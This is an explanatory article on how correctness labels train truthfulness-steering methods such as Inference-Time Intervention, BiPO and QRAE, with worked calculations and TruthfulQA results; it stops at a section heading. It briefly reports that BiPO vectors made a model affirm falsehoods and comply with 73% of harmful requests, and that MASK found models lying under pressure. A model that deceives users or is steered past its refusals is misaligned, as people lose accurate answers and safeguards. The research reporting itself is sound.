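# How correctness labels supervise truthfulness steering in language models

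## Background: steering, ranked answers and calibration

Truthfulness steering methods aim to reduce a language model's false answers without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. They edit the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it answers. Most of them learn the edit from questions paired with both true and false answers, so someone has to decide beforehand which answers are true. A correctness label records that decision, either as true/false or as a probability.

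In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, but their reference answer is that nothing in particular happens. A steering method runs the question through a model once with each answer appended and stores the model's internal numbers each time. It repeats this for many other questions, then subtracts the average of the numbers for false answers from the average for true ones. When a user later asks a new question, the method adds that difference to the model's internal numbers while the model answers. If the method works, true answers become more probable.

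### Activations and the mean-difference recipe

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that gather information from earlier tokens and output vectors. The layer adds these vectors to a running total, the residual stream, and the next layer takes the sum as input. The vector that a layer or head produces for a token is its activation. Because later layers build on earlier ones, adding to one head's activation can change which word the model outputs. Steering needs access to activations, and most experiments use open models of about 3 to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

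The mean-difference recipe is the simplest way to build the edit. Run every labelled question-answer pair through the model and record the activation z, often at the last token. Then average over the truthful answers, average over the untruthful ones, and subtract:

d = mean of z over truthful answers − mean of z over untruthful answers

This d is the steering vector. While the model answers a new question, add it to the activation with a strength α:

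z′ = z + α·d

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of hundreds or thousands. If truthful answers average (3, 1) and untruthful ones average (1, 2), then d = (2, −1). With α = 0.5, an activation of (1.5, 2) moves to (2.5, 1.5).

The labels here only determine which average each answer is included in. Swapping all of them would reverse the direction of d without changing its length, so the same steering calculation would push the model toward falsehood.

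In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) show that the mean difference is the single vector that moves negative examples' activations h₋ closest to their positive partners h₊, on average. Specifically, the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖² is smallest when v is the mean of h₊ − h₋. On a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters, the mean difference also gave the highest multiple-choice accuracy on all seven behaviours they tested. On refusal, for example, it reached 90%, against 80% for a classifier-based direction. However, none of the seven behaviours was factual truth, and the theorem concerns distances between activations rather than answer quality. The vector that is best on average can also be a poor one for a particular question.

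Researchers still start from this method. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) presents the same subtraction and additive update in its preliminaries, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adopts the method as "simpler and well-supported". *Steer2Edit* (2026) computes its truthfulness vector from TruthfulQA as a difference of means.

### Inference-Time Intervention

The recipe's use for truthfulness goes back to Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They rearranged TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labeled true or false, and recorded the activation of every attention head in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model at the last token of each pair. For each head they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether an answer is true from that head's activation alone. Many heads did no better than chance, but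 the best one reached 83.3% accuracy on pairs not used in training.

The method edits only the K heads whose probes score highest. To each head's activations it adds α·σ·θ, where θ is the truthful direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of activations along θ, and α is the size of the shift in standard deviations. A parameter sweep led to K = 48 and α = 15. The addition is the same for every token and every question, so it can be built permanently into the model's bias terms, with almost no extra computation when the model runs.

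So the labels choose the heads as well as the direction. Li and colleagues also compared several ways of getting θ. Without steering, LLaMA answered 31.6% of the questions truthfully. A random direction gave 32.3%, the probe's own weights 36.3%, and the mean difference 45.1%. They tried a direction learned without truth labels too, by a technique named Contrast-Consistent Search, which gave 34.7%. Even that one needed labels at the end, because the technique finds an axis without determining which end of it is the true one. (Later papers, Im and Li among them, describe Inference-Time Intervention as a classifier method. The probe does pick the heads, but the mean difference supplied the direction in most of the original experiments.)

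### The pairwise preference loss

A mean difference is computed by arithmetic alone, without testing whether the edited model makes the true answer more probable than the false one. Training an edit for that purpose requires a loss, which is a number that decreases as the edit improves. The usual loss comes from research on human preferences.

Give each answer a reward r, a score for how good it is. The Bradley-Terry model turns two rewards into a probability that answer A beats answer B:

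P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

(This σ is the logistic function, unrelated to the standard deviation above.) The difference between the preferred answer's reward and the other's is the margin, and the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(margin)

The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 0.13 at a margin of +2. At −2, where the pair is in the wrong order, it is 2.13. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margin even for pairs the model already orders correctly.

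*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for a separate reward model. It defines an answer's reward as β·log(π/π_ref), where π is the answer's probability under the model in training, π_ref is its probability under a frozen reference copy, and β is a constant. Minimising the pairwise loss on that reward raises the probability of preferred answers relative to dispreferred ones, giving the most weight to pairs in which the dispreferred answer still has the higher reward.

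The loss takes the order of the answers as given and contains no term for truth. Query-Routed Activation Editing (QRAE), a steering method from *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), orders the answers by how true they are.

### Correctness, honesty and preference

Three desirable properties of an answer are easy to confuse. A correct answer matches the facts, an honest answer matches what the model itself represents as true, and a preferred answer is one that somebody likes better than the alternative.

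If a model has learned the false claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and repeats it when asked, its answer is honest but incorrect. If the model represents the claim as false but repeats it because the user seems to expect it, the answer is both incorrect and dishonest, and the user may still like it best.

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguished correctness, which they called truthfulness, from honesty. They recommended truthfulness as the standard for AI systems because people can check a statement against the world without settling what it means for a machine to believe something. They also worried that a standard requiring only honesty would favour systems that come to believe whatever falsehoods are advantageous to say.

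*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It first puts a model in a situation that rewards a false statement, then asks about the same fact several times without that pressure. It takes a consistent answer to the neutral questions as the model's belief, and counts a lie when the statement under pressure contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The benchmark's definition of belief is operational and rests on consistent behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes honesty as "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true.

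Inference-Time Intervention combines an honesty motivation with correctness labels. Li and colleagues started from a gap of about 40 percentage points between the accuracy of probes on the model's activations and the accuracy of its answers. This gap concerns honesty because the activations contain information that the answers leave out. They also named the public code honest_llama. But their labels record whether each answer agrees with TruthfulQA's references, so they supervise correctness, whatever the vector turns out to pick up. A baseline that Ren and colleagues tried is closer to an honesty contrast. Its vector is the difference between activations under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to be dishonest, so computing it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Training small add-on weights toward that vector raised honesty scores by 6.6 points on a Llama 2 model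 with 7 billion parameters and by 13.1 points on the 13-billion version.

Preference labels are further still from correctness labels. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how strongly answers agreed with the user in three datasets of human choices. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, with annotators from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, votes on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while choices in Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. People's preferences seem to depend a good deal on who they are and how they are asked,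 so a preference label is a poor substitute for a correctness label even when both can be used with the same loss.

### Calibration

If the only labels are true and false, a labeller who is 80% sure that an answer is correct has to mark it true. A probability label can record the labeller's uncertainty, provided that it is calibrated. Labels are calibrated when they match observed frequency, so about 80% of the answers labelled 0.8 are correct.

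Two numbers measure calibration, and lower is better for both. If c is the stated probability that an answer is correct, and y is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, the Brier score is the average of (c − y)² over all answers. Expected calibration error groups answers into bins by c, then averages the absolute gap between each bin's average c and its share of correct answers, weighting each bin by its size.

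For example, a labeller might give 0.9 to five answers, of which four are correct, and 0.6 to another five, of which two are correct. The labels exceed the fraction of correct answers by 0.1 in the first bin and 0.2 in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error is 0.15. The squared errors over the ten answers add up to 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Other labels for the same answers would score as follows.

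| Labels | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for the first five, 0.6 for the rest | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 0.8 for the first five, 0.4 for the rest | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 ("true") for all ten | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the row with 0.6 throughout, the labeller has a calibration error of zero because six of the ten answers are correct, even though it gives every answer the same score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns of this trick. The Brier score penalises it because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities minimise its expected value.

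Published calibration figures are not always comparable. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses ten bins to compute calibration error, while Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, use 25. They also sum the Brier score over all the options of a multiple-choice question, which makes it larger. Miao and colleagues note that Direct Preference Optimization tends to worsen a model's calibration even as it improves other measures. Both metrics depend on the correctness label y, so checking whether a labeller's probabilities are calibrated requires a set of answers whose correctness has already been established by other means.

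### TruthfulQA

Much of the work on truthfulness steering trains and tests on TruthfulQA, which has 817 short questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions so that some people would get them wrong. They tested a first batch on GPT-3 and removed the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without that filter.

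Each question comes with true and false reference answers and a supporting source, often a Wikipedia page. Li and colleagues count an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, along with one best answer. These labels already rank each question's answers by truth, from best to truthful to untruthful.

An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so an abstention such as "I have no comment" counts. Human graders gave each model answer a truth score between 0 and 1, which Lin and colleagues say can be interpreted as a probability. For their main results, they converted the scores to binary labels using a threshold of 0.5.

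MC1 and MC2 are common metrics in the steering literature. MC1 gives a point if the model assigns a higher probability to one correct answer than to any of the false ones. MC2 is the share of the total probability across all reference answers that the model assigns to the true ones. EvalScope's *truthful qa*, documentation for an evaluation toolkit, links MC1 to the best-answer format and MC2 to the all-true-answers format. If a model's probabilities for four answers to the knuckle question are in the ratio 4 for the best answer, 3 for another true one, 5 for arthritis and 2 for another falsehood, MC1 is 0 because arthritis has a higher probability than the best answer. MC2 is 7/14, or 0.5. The benchmark's creators now recommend a version with only two options, because a model that sees all the options at once could pick the odd one out (*new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*).

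True*Info applies to answers that the model writes itself. It multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model that always declines to comment scores 0. Multiplying the two for each answer and then averaging can give a different result from multiplying the two averages. With a prompt that encouraged careful answers, GPT-3 was truthful 58.1% of the time and informative 63.3% of the time. The product of those averages is 36.8%, but only 21.4% of its answers were both truthful and informative. The human baseline was 87%. Human grading is expensive, so most later work uses judge models, which are language models trained to label answers as true or informative.

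On this metric, Inference-Time Intervention raised LLaMA's score from 30.5% to 42.3%. The gains were larger for two instruction-trained versions of LLaMA: Alpaca rose from 32.5% to 65.1% and Vicuna from 51.5% to 74.0%. When Li and colleagues restricted every method to 5% of the questions, putting worked examples in the prompt scored higher than steering, at 49.5% against 43.5%, and combining the two gave 51.4%.

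Vicuna's truthfulness alone rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, proportionally more than True*Info, so the ratio of True*Info to truthfulness fell from 0.93 to 0.84. Some of the added truthfulness came with less informative answers. As α increases further, the model declines to comment more and more often, and True*Info rises, peaks and then falls.

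## How a ranking of answers trains the steering edit

A mean difference uses the labels once, to decide which average each activation goes into. Preference steering uses them throughout training, adjusting the edit in small steps so that the steered model gives preferred answers more probability relative to dispreferred ones. QRAE does this with a three-level ranking and an edit that varies by question. Its loss is based on a simpler method that trains a single vector on pairs of answers.

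### BiPO: one vector trained on pairs

The simpler method is bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO). Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* after finding failures in contrastive activation addition. Contrastive activation addition gives the model a two-option question followed by "(A)" or "(B)" and uses the mean difference between the activations at those letters as its steering vector.

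One question in the method's data describes someone who finds buried gold, and option (A) is to claim it without telling anyone. Cao and colleagues put "(A)" after the question, added the method's wealth-seeking vector, and let a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model continue. The model wrote that it could not recommend claiming the wealth in secret. The method had averaged in the activation at "(A)" as an example of wealth-seeking, but that activation poorly predicted what the model would write next. They saw the same mismatch in nearly every training example for harmful requests.

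The same problem could arise with truth. Activations recorded on a true answer that someone else wrote show how the model processes that answer, which may have little to do with what would make the model generate it.

BiPO drops the letters and trains on complete answers. It starts with a vector v of zeros. For a question with a preferred answer a₊ and a dispreferred answer a₋, it computes how much v changes the log-probability of each:

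margin = β·[log(π_v(a₊)/π(a₊)) − log(π_v(a₋)/π(a₋))]

Here π_v is the model with v added to every token's activation at one layer, and π is the same model without v. The loss is −log σ(margin), as in Direct Preference Optimization, but training changes only v, not the model's weights. π serves as the reference, so no second copy of the model is needed.

The "bi-directional" part is a random sign d. Each training step draws d = +1 or d = −1 with equal chance, adds d·v instead of v, and multiplies the margin by d:

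loss = −log σ(d·β·[log(π_dv(a₊)/π(a₊)) − log(π_dv(a₋)/π(a₋))])

When d = +1, this is the loss above. When d = −1, the loss falls if subtracting v makes the dispreferred answer more probable relative to the preferred one. A vector that has a low loss in both cases can steer toward a behaviour when added and away from it when subtracted.

The same objective can train a vector towards good or bad behaviour. For hallucination, Cao and colleagues labelled fabricated answers as preferred. With the resulting vector added, Llama 2 agreed that NATO is a multinational rock band, and with it subtracted, the model answered that NATO is a military alliance. When they made compliance with harmful requests the preferred behaviour, the model went from answering 0% of such requests to answering 73%.

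The truthfulness experiment with BiPO used 327 TruthfulQA questions for training and 409 others for testing. Training paired each correct answer with an incorrect one and went through the data once. BiPO improved MC1 and MC2 substantially on Llama 2, while two methods that compute the vector directly from activations had little effect. The results were similar on Mistral, another 7-billion-parameter model.

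Researchers have since used BiPO on larger models. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), for example, describes BiPO vectors for relationship-seeking behaviour in Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. But the method does badly on some other tasks. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested it on AxBench, a benchmark that scores from 0 to 2 how well a method brings a concept, such as apple trees, into otherwise normal answers. On Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, steering at layer 10, a BiPO vector scored 0.199, compared with 0.297 for a plain mean difference and 0.698 for an instruction in the prompt.

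Wu and colleagues suspect that BiPO's weakness comes from its reference model. The BiPO loss compares the steered model with the unsteered one, which they think keeps the two close together, and the unsteered model would almost never write an answer about programming that keeps mentioning apple trees. Their own objective, Reference-free Preference Steering, removes the reference and scored 0.756 in the same test. It also promotes and suppresses concepts in different ways, adding the vector to promote one and removing the part of the activation that points along the vector to suppress one. True answers are rarely as improbable as that programming answer, so this weakness may matter less for truthfulness. However, Wu and colleagues also cite a trial on Google's production-sized Gemini models in which BiPO was less effective.

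### Other editors that learn from preferences

Some later methods keep the pairwise loss but train something other than a vector. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) trains a small network to score the model's internal state, using the pairwise loss to separate the final states of preferred and rejected answers. The preferences concern helpfulness and harmlessness, not truth. During generation, the method uses 100 gradient steps to move the model's activations toward higher scores.

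In an ablation by Ashrafi and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model trained with HH-RLHF, adding the pairwise loss alone lowered the win rate against human-preferred replies from 85.4% to 82.5%, as scored by one of three judge models. They attribute the drop to over-optimisation, since the loss keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two reference answers regardless of the model's own text. Adding a second term, which keeps the score of the model's own text close to that of the preferred answer, raised the win rate to 85.6%.

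La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, use a mean difference instead of training a vector. They compute it from 100 preferred and 100 rejected answers and add it to the residual stream at one layer. The answer pairs come from mathematics and programming, where preference mostly follows correctness. On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the mathematics vector raised accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 0.72 to 0.82, but raised the TruthfulQA score only from 0.54 to 0.55. Across five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the mathematics and programming vectors changed TruthfulQA scores by between −5.6% and +3.6% of their starting values. So a vector learned from correct and incorrect solutions to one kind of problem need not make a model more truthful about popular misconceptions.

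### How QRAE chooses the attention heads

Inference-Time Intervention edits the same heads with the same vectors for every question. Liao and colleagues argue that the heads and vectors should depend on the question, because different questions activate different pathways through the model. QRAE therefore trains two additional modules while keeping the language model's weights fixed. An estimator picks the heads, and a policy adjusts each head's vector.

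Before training either module, QRAE computes a global vector d̄ for each head, which is the mean difference over the whole training set.

The estimator takes a head's activation and predicts how much that head could improve truthfulness on the question at hand. Its training target comes from the labelled answers to that one question. QRAE appends each answer to the question, records the head's activations, and groups them into a truthful cluster and an untruthful cluster. The target is the divergence between the two clusters:

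ŝ = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (var₊ + var₋ + ε)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the cluster means, var₊ and var₋ are the average squared distances of the activations from their own mean, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a head gives activations of (3, 1) and (5, 1) on two truthful answers, and (1, 1) and (1, 3) on two untruthful ones. The means are (4, 1) and (1, 2), so the squared distance between them is 9 + 1 = 10. Each cluster has a variance of 1, so the divergence is 10/(1 + 1) = 5. If the means stayed the same and each variance rose to 5, the divergence would fall to 1, because the clusters would overlap far more.

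The estimator learns to predict this number by minimising squared error, with no pairwise loss. A new question has no labelled answers from which to compute a divergence, so QRAE uses the prediction instead. It edits the 48 heads with the highest predicted scores. The strength of each edit is the head's predicted score multiplied by the maximum strength (20 in the experiments).

### How the policy adjusts the vector

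At each selected head, the policy takes the global vector d̄ together with an activation z and returns an adjusted vector. QRAE adds that to the activation:

z′ = z + α·policy(d̄, z)

To train the policy, QRAE needs a reward for each answer. It uses

r(a) = β·log(P_policy(a) / P_global(a))

where P_policy(a) is the probability of answer a when the model runs with the adjusted vectors, and P_global(a) is its probability with the global vectors. BiPO measures improvement over the unsteered model, but QRAE measures it over a model that already has truthfulness steering. If the policy returned the global vector unchanged, every answer would have a reward of 0.

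The truth hierarchy ranks the answers to a question as best, truthful or untruthful. The rewards feed into two pairwise losses, one comparing best answers with truthful ones and the other comparing truthful answers with untruthful ones.

truthful-over-untruthful loss = −log σ(average r of truthful answers − average r of untruthful answers)

best-over-truthful loss = −log σ(r of the best answer − average r of truthful answers)

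Training minimises their sum.

Take the truthful-over-untruthful loss with one answer on each side and β = 1. Suppose that under the global vector the true answer has a probability of 1.00% and the false one 2.00%, and that the policy's vector changes these to 1.82% and 1.34%. The rewards are log(1.82/1.00) = 0.6 and log(1.34/2.00) = −0.4, which gives a margin of 1.0. The loss is then

−log σ(1.0) = log(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.313

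If somebody had swapped the two labels, the same probabilities would give a margin of −1.0 and a loss of

−log σ(−1.0) = log(1 + e) = 1.313

The difference in loss always equals the margin. The slope of the loss is also steeper for the swapped pair, at 0.73 compared with 0.27 for the correctly labelled pair, so the swapped pair pushes the policy toward the false answer almost three times as hard as the correct pair pushes it toward the true one.

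The reward counts only improvement over the global vector, so the margin can be positive while the false answer remains more probable than the true one. If the true answer's probability rose from 0.10% to 0.182% and the false one's fell from 20% to 13.4%, the margin would still be 1.0 and the loss 0.313, yet the model would be over 70 times as likely to give the false answer.

Liao and colleagues describe the loss as ranking every truthful answer above every untruthful one, but the formula compares only the two groups' average rewards. For example, two truthful answers with rewards of 0.8 and 0.4 average 0.6, and two untruthful answers with rewards of 0.7 and −1.5 average −0.4. The loss is again 0.313, even though the untruthful answer with a reward of 0.7 ranks above the truthful one with 0.4.

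### What "best" adds to truth

The best-over-truthful loss compares two true answers, so its labels have to reflect something besides truth. Liao and colleagues define the best answer as the "most truthful and comprehensive" one. For example, "nothing in particular happens" and "it will not give you arthritis" are both correct answers to a question about cracking your knuckles. Choosing between them requires judging how fully each one answers the question, and someone who only wanted to know about arthritis might reasonably choose the second. The top level of the hierarchy therefore includes a preference about what makes an answer useful.

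Suppose the policy starts by returning the global vector, so that all rewards are 0. The truthful-over-untruthful loss then pushes the average truthful reward up with a slope of 0.5, while the best-over-truthful loss pushes it down with the same slope. These cancel, so training initially pushes the best answer's reward up and the untruthful answers' rewards down, but gives the truthful answers as a group no net push.

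### What the policy receives in training and in use

To compute the reward of a labelled answer during training, QRAE gives the policy the activation recorded on that answer, whether it is truthful, untruthful or the best one. The activation has therefore already been shaped by an answer whose truth the labeller knows.

Liao and colleagues say that the vectors computed from untruthful activations maximise the probability of hallucinated answers. Their loss trains the opposite behaviour, because it falls when the vector computed from an untruthful answer's activations makes that answer less probable. On this reading, the policy learns to make a falsehood less likely when an activation resembles those recorded on it.

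When a user asks a question, no labelled answer exists. The paper describes the policy's input only as the activation that carries the meaning of the query, and doesn't specify at which tokens the policy computes its vector. The policy could receive the activation at the end of the question, or new activations as the model writes its answer. In either case, the input differs from the training inputs because it contains no finished answer.

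Multiple-choice tests are a special case because the steered model processes each reference answer in turn. If the policy recomputes its vector at each token, its input contains a candidate answer, much as in training. The policy could then work partly as a classifier, raising or lowering each candidate's probability depending on whether it resembles the true or the false answers from training. This would help more in a multiple-choice test than when the model has to write the answer itself.

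### Where the labels enter

The correctness labels enter QRAE in four places, and a systematic error would not do the same thing in each.

| Place | What the labels decide | Effect of swapping the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Global vector | Which average each activation goes into | The vector points the opposite way |
| Divergence target | Which cluster each activation goes into | None |
| Truthful-over-untruthful loss | Which answers should become more probable | Training favours falsehoods |
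| Best-over-truthful loss | Which truthful answer should gain most | Training favours the other truthful answers over the best one |

The divergence target differs from the others because its formula is symmetrical, so the distance between two clusters is the same whichever one is labelled "truthful". If every label were reversed, QRAE would still choose the same heads and editing strengths, and only the direction of the edit would be wrong. If only some labels were wrong, the clusters would be mixed, which can change which heads look useful.

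The global vector's labels also affect more of the training than its row shows. The policy adjusts this vector, and both losses measure improvement over the model steered with it. An error in the vector therefore changes both the policy's starting point and the baseline for its rewards.

The labels are not needed after training, but their effects persist in the global vectors and the two modules. All four places require someone to have ranked the answers beforehand, and Liao and colleagues identify this dependence as the method's limitation.

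### Results on TruthfulQA

The main experiments use LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Liao and colleagues train on one half of TruthfulQA, test on the other, then swap the halves. In the table, HPR stands for Householder Pseudo-Rotation, an editing method that rotates activations instead of adding a vector to them. All figures are percentages.

| Method | True*Info | Truthful | Informative | MC1 |
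|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62.0 | 69.5 | 89.2 | 39.1 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 66.4 | 67.4 | 98.4 | 41.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.5 | 71.2 | 97.6 | 39.3 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 69.0 | 79.8 | 86.4 | 41.1 |
| HPR (next best) | 78.5 | 85.1 | 92.2 | 50.1 |
| QRAE | 85.1 | 89.6 | 95 | 63.3 |

QRAE raised True*Info by 23.1 points and MC1 by 24.2. Unlike Inference-Time Intervention, it made the answers more informative as well as more truthful. It gave a non-committal answer such as "I have no comment" to 36 of the 817 questions; according to the benchmark, 56 should get one. On eight other open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, True*Info rose by 24.4 points on average.

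The True*Info column is the product of the two averages beside it (0.896 × 0.95 = 0.851). The share of QRAE's answers that were both truthful and informative could be anywhere from 84.6% to 89.6%, so multiplying the averages makes little difference at this level. The possible error is larger for the unsteered model, whose share could be anywhere from 58.7% to 69.5%.

QRAE leads HPR by 13.2 points on MC1 but by only 4.5 on truthfulness in written answers. A policy that works partly as a classifier would produce such a gap, but a simpler explanation is that QRAE trains on the probabilities of reference answers, which MC1 also measures.

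Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA for models that had not trained on any of its questions, and suspected that even worked examples in the prompt would make a model look more truthful than it is in the real world. QRAE and BiPO both train on a large part of the benchmark. Their training and test questions are different, but the same people wrote both sets, in the same style and with the same aim of catching misconceptions. According to *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, the benchmark's creators now recommend a two-option version, in which they matched the false answer to the true one in format and length where they could. The original answers lack this control, so an edit trained on them may learn how TruthfulQA's true answers tend to look as well as what makes them true.

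### Which parts of QRAE produce the gain

Most of the improvement comes from the policy. Choosing heads for each question while keeping the global vector gave a True*Info score of 74.2% and an MC1 of 46.3%. Using the policy without selecting heads for each question gave 83.3% and 61.3%, about two points below the full method on each measure.

The head selection beats the alternatives when every method uses the same global vector. Selecting heads by probe accuracy, as Inference-Time Intervention does, gave a True*Info score of 69.0%, and random heads gave 65.8%. The full method's score rose from 77.5% with 16 heads to 85.1% with 48, and using more heads added little.

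Liao and colleagues also trained the policy with each loss separately. They report True*Info and truthfulness for these runs, and dividing True*Info by truthfulness gives the informativeness column below.

| Policy training | True*Info | Truthful | Informative (derived) | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (global vector only) | 74.2 | 82.3 | 90.2 | 46.3 |
| Truthful-over-untruthful loss only | 81.3 | 88.3 | 92.1 | 59.7 |
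| Best-over-truthful loss only | 78.5 | 86.2 | 91.1 | 53.3 |
| Both losses | 85.1 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 63.3 |

The truthful-over-untruthful loss produces most of the improvement by itself. Adding the best-over-truthful loss raises truthfulness by another 1.3 points and informativeness by 2.9. Since the best answer is defined as the more comprehensive one, much of what this second loss adds seems to be fuller answers rather than truer ones. But it also improves truthfulness when used alone, from 82.3% to 86.2%, although it never compares a true answer with a false one. The differences between the best answers and the merely truthful ones in TruthfulQA evidently overlap with the differences between true and false answers.

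### Less data and other datasets

QRAE needs relatively few labelled questions to have some effect. With 10% of the data, at most about 80 questions, MC1 reached 48.7%, close to HPR's 50.1% in the main comparison. With 50% of the data, MC1 reached 58.9%. More labels were still helping at that point, though each one added less.

Liao and colleagues also trained and tested across three datasets. Two of these, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, consist of ordinary factual questions. Where a dataset supplied only one answer, GPT-4 wrote variants of it. Each cell shows how many percentage points MC1 rose over the unsteered model.

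| Trained on | Tested on TruthfulQA | Tested on Natural Questions | Tested on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 24.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Natural Questions | 6.2 | 17.2 | 8.8 |
| TriviaQA | 7.6 | 6.7 | 14.5 |

Every combination of training and test dataset improves on the unsteered model, so some of what the edit learns carries over. The gains average 18.6 points when the training and test questions come from the same dataset, and 6.4 points when they come from different ones. About two thirds of the average gain therefore disappears when the dataset changes, which supports a weaker claim than Liao and colleagues' conclusion that QRAE doesn't rely on cues specific to a dataset. The loss is greatest for the edit trained on TruthfulQA, which keeps less than a quarter of its improvement on either of the other datasets. The two ordinary trivia datasets transfer to each other somewhat better,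 with gains of 8.8 and 6.7 points, perhaps because their questions resemble each other more than they resemble questions written to provoke misconceptions.

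## Where correctness labels come from and what they measure

The correctness labels behind a ranking usually come from one of five sources, and "true" means something different in each.

| Source | What goes in | What "true" means | Typical error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written references | A question and a source to check | A person judged that the answer agrees with the source | Questions that are ambiguous or out of date | Expert time for every question |
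| String matching | A model's answer and a short reference | The two texts share enough words | Correct paraphrases count as wrong | Almost nothing |
| Judge model | A question, an answer and usually a reference | The judge model accepts the answer | Correct but incomplete answers count as wrong | A cent or two per question |
| Variants written by a model | One reference answer and an instruction to rewrite it | The variant should mean the same as the reference | The meaning shifts, or the style gives the label away | A model call or two per question |
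| Pseudo-labels | A few labelled answers and many unlabelled ones | The answer's activation resembles those of known true answers | Answers near the boundary land in the wrong class | A few dozen labels and some computation |

### Human-written reference answers

Writing reference answers by hand, as Lin and colleagues did for TruthfulQA, takes a lot of work because a person has to research every question. But researchers need labels based on such answers to check the kinds that take less work to produce.

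Human-written reference answers also contain errors. In a sample of 256 of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, 19 gave no clear time range, and the correct answers to about 15 of those could plausibly change. One of them asks when the most recent pandemic occurred. Another question in the benchmark asks what is on your mind right now. Its reference answer is "I have no comment", and its false answers include one about sports. These labels reflect a judgement about what a language model can have on its mind, which no one could check against a source.

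People also disagree about whether a new answer matches a reference. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, had three expert annotators compare each of 1,994 model answers with a reference and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two people who each mark 80% of answers as true would agree on 68% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. The experts averaged a κ of 0.80 after training and a pilot phase that they had to pass with 80% accuracy. Labeling fewer than 2,000 answers took 5,982 annotations.

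### String matching

Datasets of factual questions such as TriviaQA come with short reference answers, so a program can label a model's answer by comparing the two texts. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, divides its length by the length of each text, and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. Researchers often count an answer as correct if this score is at least 0.3.

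Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". The shared sequence is one word long, which is 1/6 of the answer and all of the reference, so the score is 0.29 and the label is "wrong". If the reference is "Franklin D. Roosevelt" and the model answers "Theodore Roosevelt", the shared word is 1/2 of the answer and 1/3 of the reference, so the score is 0.40 and the label is "correct".

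*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE-L with human labels on 200 answers that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave to questions from Natural Questions. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as wrong were wrong according to the annotators, compared with 74% for a judge model, GPT-4o mini. Both methods caught 96% of the answers that the annotators judged wrong. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L probably does better on ordinary answers. Still, its main error is to reject correct answers. Steering trained on such labels would push the model away from some true answers because they are long or use different words from the reference.

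The choice of label can also change which methods seem to work. One simple detector of false answers measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Researchers score a detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. For Mistral on Natural Questions, this detector had an AUC of 0.85 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.58 with the judge model's labels. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TriviaQA, switching to the judge's labels raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.79.

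### Judge models with a reference answer

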